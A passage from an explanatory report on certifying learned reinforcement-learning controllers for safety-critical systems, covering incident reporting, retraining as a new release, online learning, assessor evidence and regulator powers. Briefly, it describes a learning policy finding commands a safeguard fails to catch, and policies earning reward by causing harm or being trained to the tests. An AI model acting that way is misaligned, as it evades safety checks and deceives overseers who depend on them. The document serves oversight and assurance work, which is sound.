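Laws set deadlines for reporting serious harm. In the United States, medical device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will generally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. EU aviation rules also cover events that endangered an aircraft without hurting anyone, and generally require a report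 within 72 hours.

Near misses are especially useful evidence about learned controllers because they are more common than accidents and may reveal the same faults. A policy that lets the reactor reach 184 °C after a valve sticks could let it reach 195 °C on a hotter day. The safety case or the contract with the supplier can require near-miss reports where the law doesn't.

To find out why a reactor overheated, investigators need its ordinary log and a record of late messages and any action by the safeguard. These records should cover the whole sequence leading up to the event, because the mistake may have occurred an hour earlier, when the policy let unreacted ingredient build up. If other plants run the same frozen policy, the supplier should warn them at once, since they share the fault.

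### Retraining as a new release

A retrained policy is a new version even if its inputs, outputs and task stay the same, so the company needs to work out which evidence still applies.

| Evidence | After retraining the reactor policy |
|---|---|
| Measurements of the valve and pump | Still valid if the equipment hasn't changed |
| Tests of the separate protection system | Still valid if the new policy can't create a situation that they left out |
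| Validation of the simulator | Partly valid, because the new policy may visit different states |
| Proofs about the policy's outputs | The engineers have to run the verifier again |
| Failure-free hours and the rate of triggering the protection | They describe the old policy, so the count starts again |

The company should also keep the previous version and test the procedure for restoring it. Restoring the old policy won't help if the plant has changed since then.

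Sectors differ in who has to agree to a change to a controller. In a process plant, the company and its assessor may handle it without a regulator's approval. A medical device manufacturer needs new approval for a significant change unless a change control plan already authorized by the FDA covers it. EU law requires an independent body to assess how a railway company managed the risk of a significant change. Aviation rules require closer scrutiny of major changes to an aircraft's design than of minor ones. Retraining a policy shouldn't count as a minor change merely because it alters only the policy's parameters.

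### Can online learning be certified?

No sector covered here has an accepted way to certify a policy that performs a safety function and keeps learning without fixed limits. Because the policy keeps changing after assessment, the public is exposed to a different policy from the one the assessor examined. Zheng and colleagues still list certification over a system's whole life as a research challenge.

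A developer could instead seek approval for a fixed safeguard and let the policy learn behind it. The safety claim must then hold for every policy the learner could produce. Suppose the reactor may have one dangerous failure in a million hours. A policy that keeps learning might start to make dangerous proposals every minute, or 60 an hour. The safeguard could then miss only

10⁻⁶/60 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸

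of them, or about one in 60 million. Even that average may not be enough, because the learner could discover the particular commands that the safeguard fails to catch. This approach is therefore most convincing when engineers can prove that the safeguard works for every possible command.

Bragg and Habli object that tight limits on learning might prevent a controller from finding the safest behaviour. That could be true, but developers can let a copy learn in simulation, then test what it learns and release that as a new version. Bragg and Habli also ask whether a controller should update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call highly contentious. A controller could usefully collect evidence for the safety case, but if it also judged that evidence, a fault in the controller could corrupt its judgement.

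### What an independent assessor needs

Average scores alone are not enough for a proper assessment. The AMLAS documents are a good starting point, but they need several additions for an RL controller.

| What the assessor should receive | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The hazard analysis, operating domain and tolerable risk | Whether the requirements cover the important hazards, and who accepted the remaining risk |
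| The reward, cost limits and training plan | Whether the policy could earn more by causing harm |
| A working copy of the simulator and its validation results | Whether the assessor can repeat the tests and add others |
| The released policy and a record of every rejected candidate | Whether the tests used the released version, and how many policies the team tried |
| The result of every test run | How bad the worst runs were, and how often the policy broke a limit |
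| The verification plan, with dates | Whether the developers could have trained for the tests |
| The design and tests of the safeguard and fallback | Whether they share sensors, software or assumptions with the policy |
| Operating records for each version | Whether the assumptions still hold |

Rejected candidates matter because stage 4 of AMLAS-RL selects the best of several policies. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% has about a one in ten chance of scoring at least 60% in 1,000 missions. If the team tests ten such vehicles, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is about two in three. Running a new set of tests on the selected policy reduces this problem.

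### Who can demand it?

Leveson (2016) points out in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that certification schemes differ greatly in the evidence they require. An assessor needs access to that evidence, the skill to examine it and the power to stop a release, and few organisations are strong in all three.

A company's own verification team has the best access and may know the plant well, but managers can overrule it. A hired assessor can refuse to sign off, but the contract determines what the assessor sees, and the company may look for someone less strict. University researchers may have the right RL skills, but they usually have no right to a company's simulator or accident records.

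Approval bodies are in a stronger position because they can withhold permission until they receive the evidence. The FDA can do this for many medical devices, aviation authorities for aircraft, and European approval authorities for vehicles. For cars sold in the United States, NHTSA has to rely mainly on its powers to investigate and order recalls after sale. For chemical plants, whether a regulator can withhold permission depends largely on the country and on whether the site needs a permit or a safety report.

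The EU AI Act gives national authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets. Under stricter conditions, they can also demand its source code. This wording fits supervised learning better than RL, where the most important material may be the simulator and the reward function. Authorities should explicitly ask for both in a form they can run.

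Regulators also need people who can assess RL controllers. A regulator could hire its own RL specialists or send the policy to an accredited laboratory, which would test it under the regulator's authority. Lee and colleagues similarly propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check safety cases and that a shared registry store the approved versions. If two plants reported the same fault, the registry could help the regulator find every other site that relied on the same evidence.
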